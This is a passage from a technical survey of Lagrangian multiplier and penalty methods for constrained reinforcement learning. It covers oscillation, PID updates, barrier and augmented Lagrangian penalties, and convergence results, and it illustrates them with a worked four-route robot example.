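This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls x towards the constraint, and A acts as friction. The system settles on the constraint if x and λ stay bounded and A is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction. Without friction, it can oscillate forever. Platt and Barr saw undamped oscillations in a signal-decoding task with a linear objective.

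Return and cost are also linear in the visit frequencies of a policy, so the four-route robot has the same trouble. Let it choose only between route B (cost 10, return 8) and route C (cost 40, return 10), with d = 25, and let p be the share of episodes on C. Its return is 8 + 2p and its cost is 10 + 30p. If p and λ both follow their gradients continuously, then

p′ = 2 − 30λ and λ′ = η(30p − 15), so p″ = −900η(p − ½).

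The friction term is missing, so p keeps oscillating around ½ and λ around 1/15. λ rises while the cost is over budget, so it peaks when the cost returns to 25. At that point the violation is gone but the penalty is at its strongest, so the cost keeps falling to well below the budget. λ therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this 90-degree lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot.

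Discrete update steps produce larger swings than continuous motion does. If the policy takes steps of size a and λ takes steps of size η, both computed from the same batch, the swings grow by a factor of √(1 + 900aη) per round until p reaches 0 or 1 or λ reaches 0. Neural-network policies usually have some curvature, which damps the swings, but the damping is not guaranteed to be strong enough to stop their growth.

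Changing η does not remove the problem without drawbacks. In Platt and Barr's analysis, a stronger constraint force makes the oscillations faster and convergence slower. In simulations by Stooke and colleagues, raising η shrank the cost oscillations until they disappeared, but the return also fell because λ jumped between extremes and the policy could not learn steadily from the reward.

### The PID update, term by term

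Control engineers would recognise the standard update as integral control, in which the correction is proportional to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) that is common in industry. After each batch, their algorithm computes:

1. Δ = J_C − d, the present violation.
2. I = max(0, I + Δ), the accumulated violation.
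3. D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C), the latest rise in cost.
4. λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

K_P, K_I and K_D are weights, or gains, that the designer sets. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary update with η = K_I.

The proportional term corrects the lag. It raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and withdraws that part of the penalty as soon as the cost is back. For the robot, the equation of motion becomes

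p″ = −900K_I(p − ½) − 900K_P p′,

so the proportional gain supplies the missing friction. In the general equation it adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to A, a matrix that cannot be negative in any direction. The resting point does not move, because Δ is zero there. Platt and Barr had obtained similar friction by adding a quadratic penalty on violation to the objective, and in their decoding task any penalty weight from 0.02 to 2 stopped the oscillations. Stooke and colleagues point out that the quadratic penalty also adds a term in the curvature of the constraint, which can work against the damping.

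The integral term corrects persistent violation. At the constrained optimum, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term must supply all of λ*. A purely proportional controller with K_P = 0.01 would need a violation of 6.7 to produce the robot's λ* of 1/15, so the robot's cost would settle near 31.7 instead of 25.

The derivative term adds to the penalty when the cost is rising, even before the cost reaches the budget. Because of the max in the third step, it never cuts the penalty when the cost is falling. It can prevent overshoot altogether, but differences between noisy batches are also noisy. Stooke and colleagues smooth both this term and the proportional one, and they warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

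The right values for all three gains depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes λ* ten times larger, so the gains must also be ten times larger to give the same learning curve. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this change, their learning curves hardly changed when they scaled rewards up or down by a factor of ten. Their derivation explains the damping for an equality constraint in continuous time. They leave a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work and don't prove that the full algorithm converges.

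### How an early budget leaves a lasting effect

Suppose η = 0.01, λ starts at zero, and the untrained policy has a cost of 60 for its first 20 updates, after which the cost falls to zero and stays there. The values in the table are calculated from the update rule, not measured in a training run.

| Budget d | λ after 20 updates | Largest possible fall per update | Updates until λ is zero again |
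|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 25 | 7 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.05 | 220 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | never |

Cost cannot be negative, so J_C − d is never below −d and λ can never fall by more than ηd in one update. Only the largest possible cost limits how much λ can rise. A tight budget therefore makes λ rise slightly faster and fall far more slowly. After n updates at cost C, λ needs at least n(C − d)/d updates to return to its starting value. This number does not depend on η, because a smaller step size lowers the peak and slows the descent in the same proportion.

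The recovery takes longer if the cost does not fall to zero. With a steady cost of 3, λ needs 550 updates to return to zero at d = 5 and 32 at d = 25. It only has to fall to λ*, but the difference is slight when λ* is small. Throughout this period the reward has little influence on training. Under the usual rescaling by 1/(1 + λ), its weight is 1/12 when λ is 11 and 1/8 when λ is 7. A policy that trains for 200 updates almost entirely on avoiding cost may stop trying the actions that would earn reward. The arithmetic shows only that the penalty lasts. Whether this makes the final policy worse depends on how much the policy still explores.

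A cap on λ shortens the recovery. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) keeps λ between 0 and a maximum λ_max. With λ_max = 2, recovery takes 40 updates at d = 5 and 8 at d = 25, and at d = 0 λ stays at the cap. If the cap is below λ*, the penalty can never become large enough to enforce the budget. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound that helps in choosing the cap. If some known policy stays under the budget by a margin ξ, then λ* is at most the gap between the best return and that policy's return, divided by ξ. For the four-route robot, route A has zero cost and a return of 4, so the bound is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 at d = 5 and (9 − 4)/25 = 0.2 at d = 25. A tighter budget leaves a smaller margin and so needs a higher cap, which lets λ build up further.

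Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, and for λ the gradient is the violation. An idealised version that used only the sign of the violation would change λ by a fixed amount at each update, so a rise over 20 updates would take 20 updates to reverse, whether d = 5 or d = 25. Adam reverses the rise more slowly because its running average still includes the large early violations, which makes its first downward steps small. Its momentum also keeps λ rising for a while after the cost has dropped. At d = 0 and zero cost the gradient is zero, so λ stops moving once the momentum has died away.

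PID control helps mostly by preventing λ from building up, if the extra penalty moves the policy away from a cost of 60 in fewer than 20 updates. A looser initial training budget d₀ would also reduce the build-up. During recovery, with K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1, the proportional term turns negative once the cost is below budget, so λ reaches zero 10 updates sooner (after 210 updates instead of 220 in one case, and after 18 instead of 28 in the other). The derivative term has no effect during recovery because it responds only to rises in cost.

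### Moving the multiplier more slowly than the policy

The oldest remedy for oscillation is to change λ slowly enough that the policy nearly finishes adapting to each value. The best score g(λ) that any policy can reach at a given λ is a convex function, and its slope is −(J_C − d) for the policy that reaches it. This slope follows from the envelope theorem, since a change in the best policy has no first-order effect on the best score. If the policy stays close to its best response, the multiplier update is therefore ordinary gradient descent on g. Borkar's 2005 paper *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* applies the envelope theorem and stochastic approximation, the theory of updates from noisy samples, to constrained learning with an actor (the policy) and a critic (which estimates values).

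Tessler and colleagues state the step-size conditions. Let η_k be the step for λ and a_k the step for the policy at iteration k.

- The sums of η_k and of a_k are both infinite, so that neither process stops before it arrives.
- The sum of η_k² + a_k² is finite, so that the noise averages out.
- The ratio η_k/a_k tends to zero, so that λ eventually looks frozen from the policy's side.

For example, a_k = k^(−0.6) and η_k = 1/k satisfy all three conditions, and by iteration 1,000 the multiplier's step size is about 6% of the policy's. The full algorithm adds a critic that learns faster than the policy or the multiplier.

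Under these conditions, with bounded values and bounded noise, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and λ converge with probability one to a fixed point that satisfies the constraint, though it need not have the highest return. The proof also assumes that every local minimum of the cost is within the budget d. This assumption is mild when the budget is loose but becomes stronger as it tightens. For example, a local minimum with a cost of 7 meets it at d = 25 but not at d = 5. Their critic learns a discounted cost even when the constraint is on another quantity, such as average motor torque, so the local minima of the discounted cost must also satisfy the actual constraint. In the torque example, a robot that applies no torque minimizes the discounted cost and satisfies the constraint.

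Separating the speeds makes the multiplier slow, and Stooke and colleagues note that many policies may then break the limit during training before the penalty takes full effect. In the build-up calculation, the longer the cost stays at 60, the longer the recovery takes. Ding and colleagues add that a guarantee for infinitely many steps still allows arbitrarily slow convergence and any amount of overshoot in a finite run. Most practical code also uses constant step sizes, which violate the second and third conditions.

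The policy's step size can depend on λ instead of following a fixed schedule. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with λ fixed at 1 and then at 5. Of two policy learning rates, 0.0006 worked better at λ = 1 and 0.0003 at λ = 5. A larger λ makes the gradient of the Lagrangian change more sharply. Its rate of change is bounded by L_R + λL_C, where L_R and L_C are the corresponding bounds for the reward and cost gradients. They therefore set the policy's step size to 1/(2(L_R + λL_C)), or to a variant that shrinks with the square of that bound. If L_R and L_C are equal, the first choice has much the same effect as dividing the objective by 1 + λ. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the network's parameters, which they acknowledge is generally untrue in reinforcement learning.

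### Average performance and the final policy

Slow recovery has a useful side. In the calculation with d = 5, the policy spends 20 updates at a cost of 60 and 220 at zero, for an average of 1,200/240 = 5, exactly the budget. With d = 25 the average is 1,200/48 = 25. In general, clipping can only raise λ, so after N updates

average of (J_C − d) ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(ηN).

As long as λ stays bounded, the average violation shrinks in proportion to 1/N, no matter how much the individual policies oscillate. The long cautious phase offsets the early violations in this average.

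Many convergence theorems cover this kind of average in the form of a mixture policy, which randomly picks one of the policies saved during training and follows it. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy. They also object that its guarantee holds only on average over the random pick, so the chosen policy may exceed the limit by a lot. Practitioners normally deploy the final policy, to which these theorems do not apply.

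Guarantees for the final policy, called last-iterate convergence, require some form of damping. Ding and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian, both weighted by τ: an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions, and λ²/2. They update the policy and the multiplier simultaneously, with the same step size. Their proof assumes that some policy satisfies the safety constraint by a strict margin, and the update keeps every action's probability above a small minimum.

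With the entropy bonus, policies no longer tie at λ*, so λ* identifies a single policy. When each episode has one decision, the best regularised policy chooses each route with probability proportional to exp((return − λ · cost)/τ). For the four-route robot with τ = 0.1, the average cost is 32.5 at λ = 0.063, 25.1 at λ = 1/15 and 18.2 at λ = 0.070. Without the bonus, it would jump from 40 to 10 at λ = 1/15. With the bonus, the return at λ = 1/15 is almost exactly 9, the constrained optimum, although the policy takes the inferior route D in about 2% of episodes.

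Because of the λ² term, each update also multiplies λ by 1 − ητ, so λ falls even when d = 0. With η = 0.01 and τ = 1, this factor alone halves λ about every 69 updates. However, λ can hold steady only if the cost exceeds the budget by τλ. Ding and colleagues note that training against a slightly stricter limit can remove this remaining violation.

Their other method uses optimistic gradients, which extrapolate from the last two gradients. For the multiplier, the optimistic step is η(2Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}), where Δ_k is the violation at update k. This equals ηΔ_k + η(Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}), which is the PID update with K_P = K_I = η and K_D = 0, apart from clipping. Moskovitz and colleagues' *ReLOAD* (2023) applies optimistic steps to both the visit frequencies and the multipliers, and proves that the pair converges to an optimal policy and multiplier for step sizes between 0 and ½. It also reports that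 training on the reward with the multipliers fixed at their optimal values did not match ReLOAD's performance.

Lu and colleagues compare how many policy-gradient evaluations different methods need to bring both the loss of return and the constraint violation below ε. The number grows as 1/ε⁶ for the regularised method of Ding and colleagues. For their optimistic method it grows only roughly as ln(1/ε), but with constants that may be unbounded. *ReLOAD* has no stated rate. Both of Ding and colleagues' tabular results also require every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, which rules out a robot that always starts at its charging station.

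The new analysis by Lu and colleagues drops that condition. Their basic method solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely for each λ, then takes one gradient step on λ. It needs about 1/ε² evaluations in total to reach an error of ε. Because solving an inner problem for every multiplier step is cumbersome, they also analyse a version with a single policy update per multiplier step. They prove that this version needs about 1/ε^3.5 evaluations if it starts from an accurate solution for the first λ, and about 1/ε⁵ otherwise. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the work by 4, about 11 and 32 respectively. These results cover finite tables of states and actions, and an extension covers policies that are log-linear in given features, but none covers the deep networks in which Stooke and colleagues saw the oscillations.

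### Letting the policy follow a moving multiplier

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let λ keep changing. They give the policy λ as an extra input and train it to maximise the Lagrangian for every value of λ in a range. After training, the agent continues to update λ from the costs it incurs, and the policy responds to the current value.

For the robot at d = 25, the trained policy takes C when λ is below 1/15 and B when it is above. If λ starts at 0.060 and η = 0.001, the robot first takes C, which is 15 over budget and raises λ to 0.075. It then takes B, which is 15 under budget and returns λ to 0.060, and the cycle repeats. This oscillation harms ordinary training, but here it produces the right mixture of B and C, with an average cost of 25 and an average return of 9.

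The guarantee applies to long-run averages along the agent's trajectory. It assumes that at least one policy stays strictly within the limits and that training has found a near-optimal policy for every λ. A single network must therefore solve the problem for every λ, and the agent needs a cost signal after deployment. A budget-conditioned policy also takes an extra input, but that input is the safety budget rather than λ.

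### Update rules from 2026

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, start from the same control view as the PID method. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) estimates everything that pushes a system off course as one disturbance and cancels it. The model for the policy's cost x is x″ = f − λ, where f covers every influence on the cost other than λ, including reward-seeking and noise. (The printed model adds λ, but the published update rule follows only if λ is subtracted.) An auxiliary variable, the observer, estimates f from the change in cost that λ does not explain, and ω sets how quickly the estimate adapts.

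The rule also replaces the fixed target d with a reference r that starts at the current cost and approaches d smoothly:

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(x − r) + (k_d + ω)(x′ − r′) + ωk_p ∫(x − r) dt − r″,

where k_p and k_d are gains. With r = d this is a PID rule, so the moving reference is the most visible difference. It works as a budget schedule inside the multiplier update. If the cost is 60 and steady, d = 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1 per update, r is still 50.8 after 10 updates and reaches 26.4 after 50. A policy stuck at 60 for 20 updates then accumulates a violation of about 190 instead of 700, which leaves much less to unwind.

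The theorem assumes that f has bounded sensitivity to the cost and its rate of change, and that outside fluctuations and their rate of change are bounded. If ω exceeds a threshold that depends on these bounds, the observer estimates the disturbance with less error than integral control at every frequency. If ω also exceeds a second threshold, which depends on the frequency, the observer has a smaller lag too. The theorem covers only disturbance tracking and does not show that the policy converges or that its cost stays within budget. Nobody knows the sensitivity bounds of a neural-network learner in advance, so the threshold is harder to use for choosing ω than the paper suggests.

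Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the memory from the update. For a fixed policy, the exact minimiser of the Lagrangian jumps from 0 to the cap λ_max as the cost crosses the budget, an all-or-nothing response. Their replacement chooses λ to minimise

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − J_C) + λ²/(2β),

where R and C are the return and cost of one episode, E averages over episodes, and τ and β are settings. The last term makes the function strongly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, which moves continuously as the policy changes. A simple numerical search finds it without a learning rate for λ. Between the two limits, the solution satisfies

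λ = β(J_C + m − d),

where m is an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return.

Under this rule, λ does not accumulate across updates. If every episode costs 60, then m is also 60, and with β = 0.01, λ is 1.15 at d = 5 and 0.95 at d = 25, no matter how many updates the policy has stayed at that cost. Once every episode has zero cost, λ is zero at the next update. The rule can also penalize a policy that is within the budget. For example, if every episode costs 15 and d = 25, the signal J_C + m − d is 5, so λ is 0.05.

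Without an accumulated term, though, nothing forces the cost to settle at d. Yu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium solves the entropy-regularised constrained problem if β equals λ* divided by m at the optimum, but the designer would need to know λ* to compute this value. For other values of β, they bound the errors. Let Δ be the largest possible regularised return minus that of a policy that stays under budget by σ, and let C_max be the largest discounted episode cost. If λ_max is at least Δ/σ, the violation is at most Δ/(βσ) and the loss of regularised return is at most βC_max²/4. With Δ = 10, σ = 20 and C_max = 100, the bounds are 0.5/β and 2,500β, and no β brings both below 35. The real errors may be far smaller than these bounds.

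The convergence proof by Yu and colleagues covers finite tabular problems with an entropy bonus. It requires every state to have a positive starting probability, and the sensitivity of λ to the policy multiplied by the sensitivity of the best policy to λ to be less than one. The bound on the second sensitivity grows as the smallest starting probability shrinks, so β must be very small in a large task, which weakens the bound on constraint violation.

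Limits that apply in every state need a separate multiplier for each state, usually supplied by a neural network λ(s). The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which this network learns more slowly than the policy, so that it captures general trends in which states the agent can keep safe. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a network worsens the usual oscillation, because an excessive multiplier in one state spreads to neighbouring states, and the network can lose penalties that are still needed elsewhere as the policy visits different states.

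The method adds a quadratic penalty on violation, with weight ρ, which gives the same immediate response that Platt and Barr obtained this way. It also computes a target for each state, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), where F(s) measures future violation from state s and the constraint is F(s) ≤ 0. The network that outputs λ(s) is then fitted to these targets by ordinary regression. Earlier methods update the network's weights by direct gradient ascent, which distorts the size of the step in λ(s).

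Whether a multiplier can recover depends on the choice of F. One standard choice in the paper is the discounted count of future violations, which is never negative. The target is then never below the current λ(s), as in the d = 0 row of the table, so only errors in the fit can reduce an early penalty. A measure that becomes negative when the agent keeps a distance from danger would let λ(s) fall again. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under what they call standard assumptions, and that any limit of the resulting policies is feasible and optimal. Their setting has deterministic transitions and policies, and each step of the idealised algorithm exactly minimises the augmented Lagrangian over the policy, which a neural-network learner can only approximate.

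## Analysis of penalty methods: fixed weights, exact penalties and barriers

A Lagrange multiplier depends on the whole history of violations, so it lags behind the policy. Penalty methods replace all or part of it with a weight that is either fixed in advance or computed from the latest measured cost. The policy still follows the reward gradient minus the weight times the cost gradient, so the methods differ only in how the weight depends on the current cost J_C and the budget d.

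| Method | Objective to maximise | Price per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear penalty | J_R − βJ_C | β |
| Penalty on violation only | J_R − β max(0, J_C − d) | 0 within budget, β above it |
| Logarithmic barrier | J_R + (1/t) log(d − J_C) | 1/(t(d − J_C)) |
| Augmented Lagrangian | J_R − [max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d))² − λ²]/(2σ) | max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d)) |

The designer chooses β, t and σ, while training adjusts λ.

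Under each method, cost stops rising where the marginal penalty exceeds the slope of the return–cost frontier. For the four-route robot, this slope is 0.4 up to a cost of 10, and 1/15 from there to 40. With a budget of 5, the optimal multiplier λ* is 0.4, and the best policy takes routes A and B half the time each, for a return of 6. The calculations below assume that the robot can mix routes freely and knows its average cost exactly.

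### A fixed linear penalty

The budget does not appear in J_R − βJ_C, so it has no effect on the policy. No fixed β reliably selects the half-and-half mixture that a budget of 5 requires. Raising β gradually during training does not help, because the cost jumps from 10 to 0 as β passes 0.4.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that each penalty weight creates a different decision problem, and that theory has not explicitly linked the weight to the resulting return and safety. The frontier provides this link for a known finite task, but a learner doesn't have the frontier. One advantage of a fixed weight is that noisy estimates of J_C cannot make it fluctuate.

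### A penalty on violation only

Zhang and colleagues' method, P3O, penalizes only cost above the budget. With β = 0.5 and d = 5, each extra unit of cost adds 0.4 to the robot's score up to the budget and subtracts 0.1 beyond it. The robot therefore stops at a cost of 5, with a return of 6. With β = 0.3, each unit beyond the budget still adds 0.1, so the robot continues to a cost of 10, where the frontier flattens. Its return there is 8 and its penalty is 1.5, giving a score of 6.5, compared with 6 at the budget.

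A penalty is exact if some finite coefficient gives the penalised problem the same solutions as the constrained one. Here the coefficient has to exceed λ*. Let V(d) be the best return within budget, as before. If β ≥ λ*, then for every policy π

J_R(π) − β max(0, J_C(π) − d) ≤ J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ V(d).

The second inequality is the tangent-line bound on the frontier. If β is greater than λ* and the policy is over budget, the first inequality is strict, so the policy scores less than V(d). The penalty is zero for policies within budget, and the best of them scores V(d). With several constraints, β must exceed the largest of their multipliers.

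Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for β greater than or equal to the largest multiplier, but β must be strictly greater. At β = 0.4, every mixture of A and B with a cost between 5 and 10 scores 6. Their proof rules out over-budget solutions by contradiction, which requires a strict inequality.

Unlike a fixed linear penalty, this one can make the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. At β = 0.5 that policy scores 6, while always taking A scores 4 and always taking B scores 5.5. This result depends on applying the penalty to the average cost. If the designer instead penalized each episode for its own excess over 5, routes A and B would keep the same scores, but any mixture would score between them, so the robot would always take B.

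The effective penalty coefficient switches between 0 and β depending only on whether the current policy exceeds the limit, so it cannot lag. But λ* lies between the two values, so the policy keeps crossing the limit. If the robot adjusts the share of episodes on B by plain gradient steps of size 0.001, the gradient is 4 below the limit and 4 − 10β above it. At β = 0.5, the gradient above the limit is −1, so the robot needs four steps down to undo each step up. It spends about 80% of its updates over budget, although never by more than 0.04. At β = 4, it spends only about 10% of its updates over budget but can drop 0.36 below the limit. In general, the share of updates over budget is λ*/β, so a β just above λ* gives almost the right average cost but leaves most individual policies slightly over budget.

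A very large coefficient β can also increase P3O's approximation error. P3O estimates the new policy's return and cost from states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from this approximation grows in proportion to βm√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. Doubling β doubles this bound unless the designer also makes δ four times smaller.

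The designer therefore has to choose a β above λ*, but not far above it, without knowing λ*. Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. The algorithm can multiply β by a constant factor at every step of the policy update, up to a cap, and end the update early once the policy has moved too far from the old one. Alternatively, it can rescale the advantage estimates to a standard range and keep β fixed. Zhang and colleagues report stable learning over a wide range of coefficients.

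Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, smooth the sharp corner at the limit, so that policies just inside the budget also pay a little. With a coefficient in front, the smoothed penalty is

(β/k) log(1 + exp(k(J_C − d))),

where k controls the sharpness of the corner. At the limit its price is exactly β/2, so β must be at least 2λ* to keep the cost within budget. For the robot with k = 1, β = 0.5 gives a cost of 6.4, β = 0.8 gives 5, and β = 2 gives 3.6. Dey and colleagues adjust the coefficient with the ordinary multiplier update, which would eventually bring it to 0.8, but this also brings back the multiplier's lag. Without the adaptive coefficient, they prove that the best penalised score is at most m·ln(2)/k below the constrained optimum. That result does not limit the violation.

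### A logarithmic barrier

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, use a price that grows without limit as the cost approaches the budget. For the robot at d = 5, the problem is to choose the average cost c that maximises

4 + 0.4c + (1/t) log(5 − c).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.4 = 1/(t(5 − c)), so c = 5 − 2.5/t. The robot therefore stays 2.5/t below the budget. Each unit of this margin gives up 0.4 of return, so the loss is 1/t. With t = 1 the cost is 2.5 and the return 5, and with t = 20 they are 4.875 and 5.95. (If t is below 0.5, the formula gives a negative cost, and the robot simply always takes A.)

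At d = 25 and t = 20, where the frontier is flatter, the robot stays 0.75 below the budget, a wider margin than before, and again loses 0.05.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version. At the policy the barrier method converges to, let λ be the barrier's marginal penalty on cost, 1/(t(d − J_C)). If the policy maximises the Lagrangian for this λ, the Lagrangian's value is J_R + λ(d − J_C) = J_R + 1/t. This maximum is at least V(d), so the return falls short of V(d) by at most 1/t, or m/t with m constraints.

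The proof assumes that a point where the gradient is zero maximises the Lagrangian. This is true when the variables are visit frequencies, but not generally when they are the parameters of a neural network. The theorem covers the clipped PPO objective for a single policy update, not the return at the end of training. In their experiments, return and cost both rose with t, so they recommend a binary search for t, starting from the largest possible discounted return. A larger t also slowed convergence.

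A barrier penalizes cost even where the budget has no effect on the best policy. In one of their tests, a simulated robot collected apples and was allowed to touch an average of one bomb per episode. An untrained policy already met this limit, with an average of about 0.8. The barrier method reduced the average to about 0.25, with almost the same return as training without a limit. This is useful if less cost is always better, but if extra safety past the limit has no value, the barrier can reduce return without any benefit. With d = 50 and t = 1, the four-route robot averages a cost of 35 and a return of 9.67, although it could always take route C within budget for a return of 10.

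The barrier method needs a starting policy that is within budget, because it takes the logarithm of the budget minus the cost, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. An untrained robot with a cost of 60 and a budget of 5 therefore has no score. Code that uses only the formula for the penalty weight would still produce a number, −1/(55t), but a negative weight rewards the robot for incurring more cost.

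A feasible start doesn't prevent the problem, since Stooke and colleagues warn that noisy cost estimates also cause it. At t = 20 the four-route robot's average cost is 4.875, but each episode's cost is either 0 or 10. With batches of 100 episodes, the standard error is about 0.5, so about 40% of batches have an average cost at or above the limit.

One workaround is a recovery phase that only reduces cost until the policy is within budget. Another, used in the OmniSafe library's version of IPO, is to cap the penalty weight and apply the capped value whenever the estimated cost is over budget. The cap then acts like β in a violation-only penalty, so it has to exceed λ*. With a cap of 0.3 and a budget of 5, the four-route robot crosses the barrier and settles at a cost of 10.

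Test results for the barrier method differ widely. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, ran it with OmniSafe, and its final cost exceeded the limit of 25 in eight of nine tasks. Dey and colleagues found that it exceeded the limit in seven of eight tasks, but Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that it did so in only one of eight. Either a cap below λ* or differences in tuning could explain the failures, but none of these papers examines the cap.

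### The augmented Lagrangian

APPO, by Dai and colleagues, keeps the multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty on constraint violation. After each policy update, it sets λ to max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d)), which is the ordinary multiplier update with σ as the step size.

A quadratic penalty alone is never exact here, for the same reason that a purely proportional controller settles over budget. With d = 5, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the robot settles at a cost of 9, where the price reaches 0.4. Raising σ to 1 would cut the excess from 4 to 0.4, but no finite σ would remove it. With σ still at 0.1, one multiplier update removes the excess, because λ rises by 0.1 × 4 to 0.4 and the robot then settles at a cost of exactly 5. With σ = 0.01, λ needs eight updates to reach 0.4. These counts assume that the policy trains to completion for each λ, which practical algorithms do not do.

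Dai and colleagues prove that above some finite σ, the augmented problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. Near the optimum, the remaining violation is about (λ* − λ)/σ, so a larger σ keeps the cost closer to the limit before λ reaches λ*. The effective multiplier also becomes positive before the policy reaches the limit, at a cost of d − λ/σ. For the robot at λ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, it becomes positive at a cost of 1.

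The quadratic term damps oscillation, as Platt and Barr's analysis predicts, but it barely shortens the slow recovery from early violations. With d = 5 and σ = 0.1, it lowers the effective multiplier by at most 0.5 while the cost is below budget.

Early violations can have an even longer effect through σ. APPO multiplies σ by a constant greater than one whenever its measure of violation exceeds 1/σ, and the published rule never reduces σ. If σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold for the next increase falls from 10 to 5. A run that starts far over budget can therefore end with a much larger σ than a run that starts near the budget, which makes its steps in λ much larger too.

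Belouadah and colleagues argue that a quadratic penalty with one global weight responds badly to differences in how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. Where the cost is very sensitive, a strong correction overshoots, and where it is insensitive, the same correction is too weak. To first order, the smallest parameter change that removes a violation of size g has length g/‖∇g‖, where ∇g is the cost gradient. Their method, CSPO, therefore sets the price to

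λ + α max(0, J_C − d)/(‖∇g‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. With α = 0, this is PPO-Lagrangian. The extra term disappears within budget, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on accurate cost gradients, which may be noisy when unsafe events are rare.

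### Reward scale and gradient normalisation

λ* grows in proportion to the rewards, so the effect of a fixed coefficient depends on their scale. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, a violation-only penalty with β = 0.5 has the effect that β = 0.05 had before. The robot then always takes C, at a cost of 40, and no longer stops at 5 or even at 10.

The barrier keeps the robot within budget at either reward scale, but multiplying the rewards by ten shrinks its margin from 2.5/t to 0.25/t. Dividing the rewards by ten instead widens the margin to 25/t, so the robot always takes A when t is 5 or less. The augmented Lagrangian still reaches a cost of 5 after a tenfold increase in reward, but λ must increase by ten times as much to get there.

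Even when the reward function stays the same, the balance between reward and cost can also change considerably over a single training run, as Stooke and colleagues note. Their gradient rescaling uses the factor ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖, the ratio of the gradients' lengths, so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence.

When the four-route robot shifts episodes from A to B, its return changes at a rate of 4 and its cost at a rate of 10, so the ratio is 0.4, the same as λ*. If rewards are ten times larger, the ratio and λ* both become 4. At a smooth constrained optimum where the limit binds, the two gradients are parallel, so the normalised multiplier should be 1 whatever the units. Stooke and colleagues therefore call 1 an obvious starting value, although their own tests start from 0.

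The same ratio would also give a violation-only penalty a threshold that doesn't depend on the task. Suppose the penalty weight for an over-budget policy is κ times the ratio, with κ greater than 1. The penalty then lowers the cost faster than the reward gradient can raise it, because the inner product of two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths. A small enough step along exact gradients therefore always reduces the cost. This guarantee fails with noisy gradients, since noise changes both their lengths and directions.

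P3O rescales advantages for a similar purpose, but it uses the spread of the advantage estimates instead of gradient lengths. CSPO normalises only by the cost gradient, which cancels the units of cost but not those of reward. CSPO's guarantee that a policy update reduces the violation applies only when the violation exceeds G_R G_C/α, where G_R and G_C are upper bounds on the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. If the robot mixes only A and B and its one parameter is the share of B, this threshold is at least 40, but the violation cannot exceed 5, so the guarantee never applies. Larger rewards raise the threshold. When the guarantee doesn't apply, CSPO has to rely on its ordinary multiplier to bring the cost down.

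### Reusing a coefficient under a tighter budget

Because the frontier is concave, λ* never falls as the budget tightens. A violation-only coefficient that works for one budget therefore also works for any looser one, but it can fail for a tighter one. The table shows where the robot's average cost settles under each of the four methods if the designer chooses settings that might look reasonable at d = 25 and then tightens the budget.

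| Method | Setting | Cost at d = 25 | Cost at d = 15 | Cost at d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear penalty | β = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty on violation only | β = 0.1 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Logarithmic barrier | t = 20 | 24.25 | 14.25 | 4.875 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | σ = 0.1 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

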